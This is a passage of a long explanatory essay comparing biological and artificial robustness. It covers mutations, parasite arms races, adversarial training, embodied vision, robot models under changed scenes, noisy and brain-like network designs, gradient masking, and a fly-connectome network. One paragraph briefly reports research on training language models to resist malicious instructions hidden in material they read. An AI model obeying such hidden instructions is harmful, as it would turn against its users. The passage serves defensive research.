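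Gradient training can also produce mutational robustness when it includes the right noise. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) evolved 1,000 small networks that had to classify handwritten digits and copy their own genotype, a string of 100 bits. A separate network translated each string into the computer code for an offspring. They had trained this translator by gradient descent on randomly varied strings, so it had learned to tolerate copying errors before evolution began. As a result, the share of lethal mutations was 10–20% lower than estimates for viruses and yeast.

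### From mutations to the environment

Tolerance of mutations helps explain why organisms withstand heat or hunger only if the two kinds of robustness occur together. Lehner (2010) tested this in *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, using data on 4,656 strains from the yeast deletion project. For each missing gene, he compared the number of environments in which the strain grew poorly with the number of second deletions that made it sick or killed it. The first number measures how much the gene normally protects the cell against its surroundings, and the second measures how much it protects against other mutations.

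The rank correlation between them was 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Noise in the measurements lowers this correlation. Two laboratories' measurements of environmental sensitivity correlated with each other at 0.39, and two large sets of genetic measurements at 0.41. In the four large comparisons between one genetic and one environmental dataset, the correlation averaged about 0.32. A standard correction for noise divides this by √(0.39 × 0.41), which gives about 0.8. This figure is rough, because the laboratories also tested different conditions, but it suggests that largely the same genes protect yeast against genetic and environmental disturbances. Genes that kept cells uniform in shape also tended to protect against both, though this link was weaker.

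Some of the correlation may arise because a cell already sick from one missing gene does badly under any additional stress, even if the gene has no special protective role. The data also come from removing genes one at a time in a single species, so they don't show that lineages more tolerant of mutations evolve greater tolerance of heat.

Lehner thinks organisms became robust to mutations mostly because they were selected to cope with changing environments. Direct selection for mutational robustness requires very high mutation rates, whereas a gene that helps a cell survive a hot day is useful immediately. Mutations and heat can do similar damage, for instance by making proteins lose their shape, so selection for coping with heat could also produce tolerance of mutations. On this view, the robustness of ordinary organisms owes little to survival of the flattest and more to varied surroundings.

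Networks don't seem to share protection between disturbances as readily as organisms do. ResNet50's tolerance of geometric patterns didn't even extend to patterns in new colours. If Lehner is right, ordinary training mainly lacks the wide range of tests that evolution had, along with some internal mechanism that lets a defence against one disturbance work against another.

### Arms races and adversarial training

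The hardest tests come from opponents that adapt. Parasites are probably the closest natural counterpart to adversarial training, because selection favours the variants that best defeat current hosts. In 2007 Ellen Decaestecker and colleagues revived dormant water fleas and a bacterial parasite from layers of mud in a Belgian pond. On average, the water fleas were more vulnerable to parasites from their own layer than to those from older or younger layers. The parasite apparently kept adapting to its current hosts within a few years, and neither side gained a lasting lead.

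Adversarial training can keep its gains better than this. The Go program from the ninth round of Tseng and colleagues' experiment beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, because its training data still included games against them. It lost to new attackers, but that doesn't set it apart from water fleas, which also still get infected.

Arms races between predators and prey can produce extreme but often very specific robustness. Some rough-skinned newts in western North America carry enough tetrodotoxin, a nerve poison, to kill several people. Garter snakes that eat them have evolved altered nerve channels that the poison can't easily block. The altered channels don't protect against most other poisons, and some of the resistant snakes crawl more slowly. Similarly, adversarially trained networks gain protection that is partly specific to one kind of attack, and they perform worse on ordinary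 inputs.

Experiments with AI systems support the claim that adapting opponents make better tests than fixed ones. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes training language models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Models trained against attackers that kept learning improved faster and ended up more robust than models trained against frozen attackers. In a two-player game described in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), programs trained against a varied population of opponents were harder to exploit than programs trained alone, but an opponent trained to beat any one of them still eventually won more than half of its games.

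The comparison leaves out several differences between natural and artificial opponents. A parasite, for example, has to stay alive and spread while it attacks, which rules out many attacks that would hurt the host. An artificial attacker usually has no such limits, and in cooperative games it can make a partner fail by sabotaging the task. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) describes a method that prevents this sabotage. In a cooking game, a program that scored 240 points with a copy of itself scored only 4.6 with a partner trained by this method to expose the program's weaknesses. Unrealistic opponents therefore don't explain every weakness in systems trained by self-play.

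The stakes also differ between predator and prey. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs pointed out that a rabbit that loses a chase dies, while the fox only misses a meal, so selection for escaping may be stronger than selection for catching. In adversarial training, the developer decides how much effort goes into each side. Finding attacks can easily take more computation than training the defender. Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much for it, and they think this was the main limit on how many attacks the defender could learn from.

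Organisms also face many threats at once. A snake that resists newt poison still has to survive hawks, parasites, cold winters and years with few newts, and a defence that made it helpless against any of these would disappear. Adversarial training for images usually covers one kind of small change to ordinary pictures. Some researchers have begun to vary more than one thing at once. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that chooses the opponent and the environment together, because an opponent that is easy to beat in one environment may be hard to beat in another.

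Many animals can change their defences during an attack. When a new virus infects a person, the immune system already has cells with a vast variety of randomly assembled receptors. The few whose receptors fit the virus multiply, and some of their descendants mutate and compete to bind it more tightly. This mutation and selection happens within one body over days and weeks, and some of the successful cells survive for years. Adversarial training normally ends before release, so the network stays the same while an attacker can keep searching for weaknesses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that Go programs could instead update themselves during the attacker's search.

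## Whether the gap comes from having a body

An animal that meets something confusing can move, look again or touch it without waiting for another round of training. According to the body explanation, this is why organisms are more robust than networks. The explanation combines five claims that need separate tests: animals are robust because they move their eyes and heads to get new views, because they learn from continuous experience, because they act and see the results, because their bodies absorb disturbances mechanically, and because they have to stay alive.

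A body could help at the moment of a disturbance or, much earlier, by shaping what the brain learned. Laboratory tests of perception remove most of the first kind of help. The monkey whose neurons Guo and colleagues attacked had to keep its eyes on one point while still pictures flashed up, and most people in similar experiments saw each picture for less than a second. Even people with unlimited time saw only a flat picture, which doesn't reveal a new side when the viewer moves. These experiments may therefore understate how robust animals are in ordinary life. People were still far more robust than standard networks, though. Movement during the test can't explain that, but a lifetime of earlier movement might.

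### Taking another look

When a camera moves, the pixels no longer line up with the pattern an attacker computed, so an attack designed for one view often fails from another. If an attack has a 30% chance of fooling a network, independently in each view, a majority vote over nine views would be wrong about 10% of the time.

An attacker can plan for movement, however. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, computed changes that work on average over many views:

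$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_{\text{target}}\mid t(x'))\big]$$

Here *x*′ is the altered surface pattern of an object, *t* is a random combination of angle, distance and lighting, and *P* is the probability the network assigns to the label the attacker wants. A further term keeps the change small. They 3D-printed a turtle with such a pattern and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs and a turtle in 2. Combining views would make this worse, since a majority vote over nine independent views would be wrong about 99% of the time. Movement does make the attack harder, because fooling the network across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the pattern.

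Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, measured how much movement helps a face recognition system when an attacker adds a patch to a face to make it pass for someone else. Moving the camera at random cut the success rate of three kinds of attack to 4–8%, but an attack optimized over 3D viewpoints still succeeded 77% of the time. A network that combined different views lowered that rate to 31%. Learning where to move lowered it to 11%, and further improvements in training lowered it to 7%.

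Looking again helped much more when the system could remember earlier views and choose the next one. But the network that combined views had also trained on faces with patches, so part of the improvement comes from a kind of adversarial training. The defence was also weaker when the task was recognizing 3D objects. There, an attack adapted to it succeeded 29% of the time, while the same kind of attack succeeded at least 45% of the time against defences that used a single view.

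Real robots have the same problem. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, tested misleading patterns on robots whose camera moves with the gripper. Flat patterns lost much of their effect at steep angles, but patterns covering a whole object lost less and still misled a real robot in most trials. Movement can help the attacker, because a robot that heads for the misleading object keeps it in view.

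### A sharp centre and blurred edges

The human eye sees fine detail only in a small central area called the fovea, and people move their eyes several times a second to point it at new things. Imitating this uneven sharpness in a network is called foveation. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) suggests that it might help because networks usually still recognize an object when its position or size changes, but an attack pattern often stops working.

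In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested two systems that classify a picture from close-up glimpses. Under attack, these systems were two to three times as accurate as a standard network. But the attacks were computed on other networks and took no account of the glimpses. An attacker who knows the whole system can compute the gradient through such processing, as Elsayed and colleagues did when they added the eye's blur to their ten networks.

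*Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that combines information at three scales and fully processes only selected parts of a picture. Its average accuracy under attack was 33.3%, compared with 26.3% for a standard transformer. But a version that processed every part scored 32.5%, so selecting parts added only 0.8 percentage points at this setting. Selecting far fewer parts raised accuracy under attack to 45.9%, but lowered accuracy on pictures with ordinary noise, blur and bad weather to 48.2%, below the standard transformer's 56.0%. The model also has no real eye movements or blurred edges, so most of its advantage probably comes from its architecture.

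### Video from infants' head cameras

Movement also affects what a brain learns. As a child walks round a cup, its image keeps changing, but it remains the same cup. A network can learn from this without labels if training makes its outputs *f* for neighbouring video frames similar:

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}_t\,\lVert f(x_t)-f(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

A second term has to stop the network from giving every frame the same output. In principle, the network then learns to ignore changes of angle, distance and light.

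Researchers have trained networks on video from cameras that infants wore on their heads. In 2024 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake reported that networks trained on 200 hours of one child's video did on average about 70% as well as a strong network trained on ImageNet. The same year, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one child and the speech that child heard. Given a word, the network picked the matching picture out of four about 62% of the time. Saber Sheybani and colleagues found in 2023 that networks learned best when training began with video from the youngest infants, because that video was slower and simpler.

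These experiments mostly measured recognition rather than robustness, and the evidence on robustness comes from tests of children. Lukas Huber and colleagues reported in 2023 that children aged four to six recognized distorted pictures better than networks trained on ImageNet, and estimated that the children had needed relatively little visual experience to do so. The amount of data therefore doesn't explain the children's robustness. Continuous experience might explain it, but so might the structure a brain starts with. The head-camera networks also did not control where the camera pointed, whereas the child chose what to look at.

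### Acting and seeing the result

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens must move themselves to learn to guide their movements by sight. They raised pairs of kittens in the dark, except for a few hours a day in a carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kittens later reached out their paws correctly for a surface and avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither until they had spent some time moving freely.

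Georg Ostrovski and colleagues ran a similar experiment with game-playing programs in 2021. A program that learned only from another program's play usually did far worse than that other program, although both trained on the same data. A learner that never acts can't test its own predictions to find out which are wrong. However, both experiments measured ordinary skill, and a skilled system can still be brittle.

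The best-known demonstration that acting can restore a lost ability is by Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*. Their robot had six legs and 18 motors. Before any damage, a program simulated millions of ways for the intact robot to walk and kept about 13,000 good ones that used the legs in different proportions. When the damaged robot noticed that it was walking slowly, it tried a promising gait, measured its speed, and revised its predictions for similar gaits. After one test, the revision is roughly

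$$\hat v_{\text{new}}(b)=\hat v(b)+k(b,b_1)\,\big(v(b_1)-\hat v(b_1)\big)$$

where *b*<sub>1</sub> is the gait the robot tested, *v* is measured speed, *v̂* is predicted speed, and *k* is the similarity of two gaits, from 0 to 1. Suppose the robot expected 0.30 metres per second and managed only 0.05. A gait with a similarity of 0.8 and a predicted speed of 0.28 would drop to 0.08, so the robot would try something quite different next. One failure can rule out a whole family of gaits.

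When one leg was shortened, unpowered or missing, or two legs were missing, the robot found a new gait in a median of 66 seconds and 8 trials, without needing to identify the damage. Its median speed was then 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second, compared with 0.32 before the damage. A standard hand-designed gait reached at most 0.05 metres per second on the damaged robot.

Trial and error succeeded because the robot already had thousands of different ways to walk stored in memory, which is a form of degeneracy. When Cully and colleagues searched all the possible motor settings without these stored gaits, they found no gait that worked.

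Later robots adapted with less human help or in less time. In *Reset-free Trial-and-Error Learning for Robot Damage Recovery*, Chatzilygeroudis, Vassiliades and Mouret (2016) extended the approach to rooms with obstacles, where damaged robots recovered, without human help, most of their ability to move. In 2021 Ashish Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in simulations with randomly varied ground, friction and loads, and the real robot adjusted to new conditions in a fraction of a second. Much of that robot's ability to adjust came from the varied training.

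### Robots that fail when the scene changes

If physical action made networks robust, robots should cope well with changed surroundings. Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output movements. LIBERO is a common set of simulated tasks for these models, such as putting groceries in a basket. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) tests the models on altered versions of these tasks. According to *DIVA* (2026), there are 10,030 variants, each changing one of seven things, and the official rules allow no training on the changes.

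*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compared models under four of these changes: camera position, lighting, background and image noise. OpenVLA-OFT and UniVLA, two models from 2025, succeeded in about 95% of the ordinary tasks, but their success rates fell by an average of 37.6 and 52.3 percentage points under the changes. The success rate of DILL, a method that Kim and colleagues designed to suppress shortcuts, fell by only 12.5 points. However, DILL succeeded in only 81.6% of the ordinary tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded more often than DILL under new lighting and backgrounds.

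In another of their experiments, they trained a model on one group of tasks filmed from the left and another filmed from the right, then swapped the views. The model never completed the task it was told to do, and usually carried out one it had learned from that camera angle instead. With DILL, success rose to 58%. The original model had an arm to move but still used the view as a shortcut, just as image classifiers rely on grass to recognize cows.

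Newer models do better, but not under every change. The table gives success rates in percent from *ΔWAM* (2026) for OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, and from *RoboSeed* (2026) for ABot-M0. This version of OpenVLA-OFT did better under camera changes than the one Kim and colleagues tested.

| Model | Ordinary tasks | New camera view | New starting pose | New lighting | New background | All seven changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
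| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6 | 55.6 | 21.7 | 92.7 | 91.0 | 67.9 |
| ABot-M0 | 96.8 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 | 80.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 77.5 | 96.9 | 94.6 | 85.7 |

The starting pose is the position of the robot's own arm, so OpenVLA-OFT was most brittle to changes in its own body's position. On a harder set of two-armed tasks, π0.5's score fell from 78.4% to 58.6%. In one real-robot test in *ΔWAM*, green light lowered π0.5's score for moving ingredients from 0.73 to 0.10, though each figure averages only three trials.

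π0.5's robustness to ordinary changes doesn't protect it from deliberate ones either. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai and colleagues, 2026) showed that a single patterned object could mislead it in several tasks. *Tex3D* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) showed that other robot models could be made to fail in a similar way, both in simulation and on real robots.

A defender of the body explanation could reply that most of these models learned by copying recorded demonstrations, so they resemble the carried kitten more than the walking one. Practice seems to help. In *AgenticRoboRL* (2026), a model that plans a robot's steps succeeded in 66.7% of LIBERO-Plus variants after learning from examples and 72.2% after reinforcement learning. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026), trial and error alone raised a model's success on LIBERO from 1.6% to 74.4%. Partway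 through training, the model solved 39% of a group of longer tasks it hadn't practised, up from 0.4%.

However, training on images can work almost as well as extra physical experience. *GenPA* (2026) describes a robot controller built from an image generator. Unlike π0.5, it did not train on other robot data before learning the LIBERO tasks, yet it scored within about two points of π0.5 on LIBERO-Plus.

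Checking an action before carrying it out can also help. In *LEAP* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes down the conditions a movement must meet, a solver finds a movement that meets them, and the system checks the movement against the same conditions before the robot moves. In three tasks with a real robot arm, it succeeded in 13 of 15 attempts, compared with 5 of 15 for GPT-6 Astra. In *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a robot model proposes several actions, and the system simulates each one and chooses the one whose outcome best matches the model's written plan. This improved performance by up to 15%. So a language model or a simulator can provide part of what the body explanation attributes to a body.

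### Limbs that absorb disturbances

Some disturbances never need to reach the brain. A springy leg behaves roughly like a mass on a damped spring:

$$m\ddot x+c\dot x+kx=F(t)$$

where *x* is how far a push *F* has moved the body sideways, *m* is its mass, *c* its damping and *k* its stiffness. After a brief push, *x* returns to zero without any sensor or nerve signal. Under a steady push, the body settles at *x* = *F*/*k* instead, whereas the integral feedback in *E. coli* removes a steady error completely.

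In 2002 Devin Jindrich and Robert Full mounted tiny cannons on running cockroaches and fired them to give the insects a sudden sideways shove. The cockroaches began to recover after about 13 milliseconds, roughly as quickly as their fastest reflexes act, which suggests that the mechanics of their legs and muscles helped stabilize them. A dead trout can move upstream in the swirling water behind an obstacle because its flexible body bends with the swirls. In 1990 Tad McGeer described a two-legged machine that walked down a gentle slope with no motor or controller.

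This robustness is real but narrow. Machines like McGeer's fall over if they hit a large enough bump, and springy legs don't help an animal recognize a cow on a beach. At most, good mechanics leave the brain with fewer disturbances to handle.

### A need to stay alive

A living thing has to keep its temperature, energy and other internal conditions within limits. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned this into a reward for learning:

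$$r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

A system can be rewarded for bringing its body's internal state closer to an ideal state. This reward signal could make the system more robust because it registers harm from any cause, including causes nobody foresaw. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed in 2019 that engineers build robots that need to regulate their internal state in this way.

There is little evidence yet that this would make robots more robust. Cully and colleagues' robot had a very limited version, in which a drop in speed, whatever its cause, triggered a search for a new gait. Mayflies and quolls also have to stay alive, but mayflies still lay eggs on asphalt and quolls still eat toxic toads, since a warning from the body can't help if it comes after a fatal mistake.

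### Separating a body from varied data

A moving body collects varied data, so a comparison between a robot and an ordinary image classifier can't reveal which of the two matters. A better experiment would extend the kitten carousel to four groups of networks with the same architecture, number of video frames and amount of computation:

| Group | What the network learns from |
| --- | --- |
| Driver | Video from a robot that it controls |
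| Passenger | The driver's video in its original order |
| Shuffled passenger | The same frames in random order |
| Random cameras | Frames from cameras at random positions in the same rooms |

If networks that control a body were more robust than networks that only receive the same footage, acting would be the reason. If the networks that only receive footage did better than networks given it in shuffled order, the reason would be continuity. If the shuffled footage still produced more robust networks than random camera views did, the reason would be the particular views that come from moving a body. Researchers would then repeat these comparisons in rooms with more varied objects and lighting. If networks trained on random views of varied rooms did as well as networks that controlled a body in plain ones, variety could replace a body.

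The experiment would test each network first on still pictures and then on objects it could move around, using both ordinary changes and attacks that take its movements into account. This would separate what a network learns from having a body from what the body adds during the test. The experiment would also need many drivers and passengers, because a driver's video may suit the driver's weaknesses better than the passenger's.

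The closest existing result favours varied training data as the explanation, at least for vision. *AgenticRoboRL* lists a version of OpenVLA-OFT that trained on LIBERO-Plus scenes. Under new camera views, it succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for the version in the table above, which had the same robot body. From new starting poses, it succeeded only 30.3% of the time. Unless its training covered those poses poorly, they would be a good place to look for something that varied data can't replace.

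## Whether the gap comes from architecture

Varied training data seems able to replace much of what a body might contribute, at least in vision. If architecture explains the gap, a network built more like a brain should be more robust even with the same data and the same kind of training. Researchers have proposed five features of brains that might provide this robustness: noisy neurons, a fixed early stage of vision, recurrence (connections that carry signals around in loops), sparse activity (only a few neurons respond strongly at any moment), and wiring that grows from a compact genome. Most trained networks lack these features or use them differently. Dropout, for instance, adds noise during training but normally not afterwards.

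### Noisy neurons

When an animal sees the same picture repeatedly, neurons in its cortex respond differently each time. This noise could protect perception by hiding small changes. Suppose a layer of a network adds random noise of standard deviation *σ* to each of its outputs, and an attack on the picture shifts those outputs by a total distance Δ. Whatever the later layers compute, the attack can change the probability of any answer by at most

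$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If Δ is half of *σ*, the limit is about 20 percentage points. Two objects whose outputs lie 6*σ* apart are still easy to distinguish, since the best possible classifier would confuse them only 0.1% of the time. Doubling the noise would lower the limit to 10 points, but it would also raise this error rate to 6.7%.

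In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) found that noisy networks do seem to work this way. They compared a standard ImageNet network, an adversarially trained one and a VOneNet, whose noisy first stage imitates the primary visual cortex of primates. In each layer they measured how widely the responses to attacked versions of a picture spread. Adversarial training kept the spread small. In the VOneNet the spread grew, but the responses to the unaltered picture spread out too, so the two sets of responses overlapped.

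They also added noise to a speech network, just after a stage that imitates the ear. The network had to identify which of 793 words was in the middle of a two-second clip. A medium amount of noise made it most robust. Adding noise only during training helped, and keeping it on during the test helped more.

The direction of the noise may matter as well as its amount. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, measured how attacks shifted the activity of one layer in a small network that classifies pictures of clothing. They then added noise that varied most in those directions and retrained the later layers on unaltered pictures. Under a white-box attack with *ε* = 0.1, this network scored 54%, compared with 26% when noise of the same strength had no preferred direction. Against an attack that uses no gradients, the advantage was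 much smaller and appeared only for the largest changes. Noise modelled on one white-box attack worked about equally well against others, but noise modelled on one natural alteration, such as motion blur, usually did little against other natural alterations.

### A fixed early stage

An animal's eyes and early visual areas process every image in much the same way, whatever the animal is looking for. A similar fixed stage in a network could remove fragile details before training makes the network depend on them.

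Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, tested two such stages. One used foveation, which keeps the finest detail at one point. The other took crops of several sizes around a point and shrank them all to the size of the smallest. The networks with these stages averaged their answers from five viewing points, and one of the comparison networks did the same with ordinary crops. Against small attacks, with *ε* up to 0.02, the two stages raised accuracy by 0 to 30 percentage points. On unaltered ImageNet pictures, the foveation network was 1.6 points more accurate than the best comparison network, and the multiple-crop network was 5 points less accurate. On CIFAR-10, both were less robust than an adversarially trained network, and their accuracy was about zero at *ε* = 0.05.

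More recent work imitates gap junctions, direct electrical links between neighbouring cells in the retina. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) reports three networks with simulated gap junctions and added noise. They scored 76%, 70% and 79% under a single-step attack and 83%, 69% and 85% under projected gradient descent, against a baseline of about 89%. Two of the three did better against projected gradient descent, the stronger attack, which often means that the attack failed for reasons that have little to do with robustness.

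### Hidden gradients

A white-box attack follows the gradient, so it works only if the gradient leads towards a harmful change. Some defences make the gradient useless while leaving the harmful changes in place, a problem that researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the loss rises steadily as an attacker increases an input value *x*, but with a tiny ripple on top:

$$L(x)=x+0.01\sin(1000x)$$

The gradient is 1 + 10 cos(1000*x*), which has the wrong sign at about 47% of points. Increasing *x* by 0.1 still raises the loss by at least 0.08, but an attack that follows the gradient in small steps gets stuck on the nearest ripple. Noise in a network can have a similar effect, because each gradient is computed from only one random draw. An attacker can average the gradient over many draws, attack a smoother copy of the network, or use an attack that needs no gradient.

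According to *MUTEN* (2021), seven of nine defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on gradient masking. One way to check for it is to remove the limit on how much an attacker can change an image. An attacker who can set every pixel to any value can always fool a classifier, so accuracy should fall to zero. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that a network for reading marks on ballots kept 16% accuracy under such an attack, which shows that the attack was failing.

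Fixed early stages need the same scrutiny as noise. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a front end that hid gradients even though every step in it was differentiable. VOneNets may have a similar problem. In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, Hoak, Li and McDaniel had to drop all seven VOneNets from a comparison because altered or masked gradients kept AutoAttack from running on them. They suggest that earlier studies may have overestimated VOneNets' robustness. But Dapello and colleagues averaged gradients over the noise when they attacked their new noisy networks, so masking probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

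### The dispute over multi-resolution self-ensembles

The defence proposed in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan, August 2024) shows how hard it can be to settle such questions. It uses a network that receives several copies of a picture at different resolutions, with random noise and shifts loosely modelled on the small movements of the eye. Several layers each give an answer, and a rule called CrossMax combines them. CrossMax first rescales the scores so that no single layer or class can dominate, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers. An attack that controls only one or two layers therefore can't decide the result.

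Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. When they let an attack change a blank picture without limit, the result looked like the target class, which seemed to show that the gradients were meaningful.

In November 2024 a team including Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr reported an attack that reduced the accuracy almost to zero. Fort then found an error in their code. The attack ran for up to 20 rounds, and in each round the code applied the limit of 8/255 to changes from the previous round's picture instead of the original. The changes could therefore add up to 160/255, large enough for anyone to see. The team acknowledged the mistake.

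A corrected version of *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) first tested the original evaluation. The researchers altered the defended network so that every picture was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, but the attack from that evaluation found one only 60% of the time. They then built a stronger attack in stages, each keeping the earlier improvements. The table gives accuracy on 100 test pictures.

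| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Further refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from computing the attack on a copy of the model that simply averaged the layers' outputs. CrossMax's apparent robustness had come more from hiding the gradient than from resisting the attack. Zhang and colleagues also point out that meaningful-looking attack images do not prove a model is robust.

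In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports a preliminary robust accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that combines 54 layers. He also argues that some successful attacks change what a picture shows. He showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures, one of a house and one of the sea, with a short list of labels. Most people labeled the house a road and the sea a mountain, as the network had.

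Two pictures and a short list of labels are weak evidence, although Bartoldson and colleagues also found that many successful attacks had altered what a picture showed. The 14% and 20% figures describe different versions of the network, so they don't really conflict. Both are far below the original 48%, and below the 44% that adversarial training has reached on CIFAR-100. Still, a standard network scores about zero under attacks of this size, so the design seems to give some real protection.

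### A network with a fly's wiring

All these networks use one or two ideas from brains. FlyNet, which Janne Lappalainen and colleagues published in 2024, copies the wiring of the whole circuit that detects motion in a fruit fly's brain. Its 45,669 neurons and 1.51 million connections follow a map of a real fly's brain. Training adjusts only 734 parameters, such as how quickly each type of neuron responds.

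Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, tested FlyNet on a task that matters to flies. A computer-generated ball or cube approaches, and a small decoder uses the network's activity to predict whether the object will hit or miss. They compared FlyNet with two networks that had the same types of neuron but learned their own wiring, with several convolutional networks, and with RAFT, a large network that estimates motion in video. The scores below are average accuracies over a range of disturbance sizes, and computation is in billions of operations.

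| Network | Computation | Noise on the object | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FlyNet | 0.186 | 0.989 | 0.379 | 0.569 |
| Learned wiring, 7.5 million connections | 0.783 | 0.991 | 0.537 | 0.658 |
| Learned wiring, cut to 1.5 million | 0.183 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.675 |
| Convolutional, 2 video frames | 78.8 | 0.931 | 0.385 | 0.592 |
| Convolutional, 10 video frames | 71.7 | 0.993 | 0.448 | 0.605 |
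| RAFT, 12 passes | 27,402 | 0.986 | 0.766 | 0.793 |

FlyNet scored at least 0.87 under all six ordinary disturbances, which included flicker, jitter and fog, and used about 147,000 times less computation than the largest version of RAFT. Garcia-Duran and colleagues combine the two figures by dividing robustness by the logarithm of computation. That measure favours small networks so strongly that even a perfect RAFT would have scored lower than FlyNet, so the separate figures are more informative.

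However, the fly's wiring did not make the network more robust. The two networks with learned wiring beat FlyNet under almost every disturbance, and the smaller one needed slightly less computation. FlyNet's efficiency therefore seems to come from having few connections, and other wiring with equally few can match it. The comparison is limited because the smaller learned network had 1.5 million adjustable parameters against FlyNet's 734, and a single trained network represented each design. FlyNet also lacks spikes, random variation, and the later neurons that trigger a real fly's escape.

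### The same weakness as a real illusion

The attacks changed the pattern on the approaching object until FlyNet classified a collision as a miss. These changes were visible. The smallest ones that caused this error in at least 80% of frames typically altered a point in the pattern by 13% of the brightness range.

To find out why the patterns worked, Garcia-Duran and colleagues looked at how flies detect motion, which is by comparing neighbouring points at slightly different times. Suppose *C<sub>i</sub>* and *C<sub>j</sub>* are the brightness at an inner and an outer point, relative to the average. The comparison is

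$$g(\tau)=\big\langle C_i(t-\tau)\,C_j(t)-C_j(t-\tau)\,C_i(t)\big\rangle$$

where *τ* is a short delay and the brackets stand for an average over times and pairs of points. The edges of an approaching object move outward, so the brightness at the inner point soon appears at the outer one. The first product is then large and *g* is positive. If the object swaps dark for light during the delay, one factor in each product changes sign, so *g* turns negative and signals that the object is shrinking. This is how the reverse-phi illusion fools real flies. In FlyNet, the estimated probability of a collision dropped at each swap and then recovered.

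The misleading patterns also made *g* negative, without any swap. In a further test, Garcia-Duran and colleagues designed patterns only to lower *g*, without using FlyNet. The probability of a collision fell to about 0.3, while patterns designed to raise *g* kept it above 0.8. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the failure, because the researchers could adjust a misleading pattern until FlyNet was right again, even though the adjusted pattern was just as unlike the training patterns.

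The match is weaker inside the network. Misleading patterns moved the activity of the motion neurons about 20% of the way from normal to the reverse-phi response, but the adjusted patterns also moved it 15% of the way. The study didn't test the patterns on real flies. If they also fooled flies, this would be the first time an attack on a model of a brain had predicted a new illusion in the animal.

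### Recurrence and time

Elsayed and colleagues thought that feedback might make people more robust. Feedback signals travel from later visual areas back to earlier ones, where a first impression could help correct the details.

RAFT allows a partial test because it can refine its estimate repeatedly with the same weights. Increasing the number of passes from 1 to 12 raised its score under the ℓ∞ attack from 0.674 to 0.793. But the extra passes made no difference against attacks designed on other networks or attacks without gradients, and they made RAFT more vulnerable to jitter and fog. With 12 passes, RAFT scored only 0.741 against ℓ∞ attacks designed on other networks, lower than against attacks designed for it. Masked gradients typically produce this pattern, so some of the benefit may not be real. In a version of RAFT that received the same coarse input as FlyNet, extra passes had little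 consistent effect.

Combining information over time helped more clearly. With noise on the object, the convolutional network that received ten video frames made about a tenth as many errors as the one that received two, and it did better under every ordinary disturbance. FlyNet's neurons respond gradually, which averages out flicker and noise in a similar way. Averaging helps much less against a misleading pattern on the object, because the pattern stays the same from frame to frame.

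### Sparse activity and wiring from a genome

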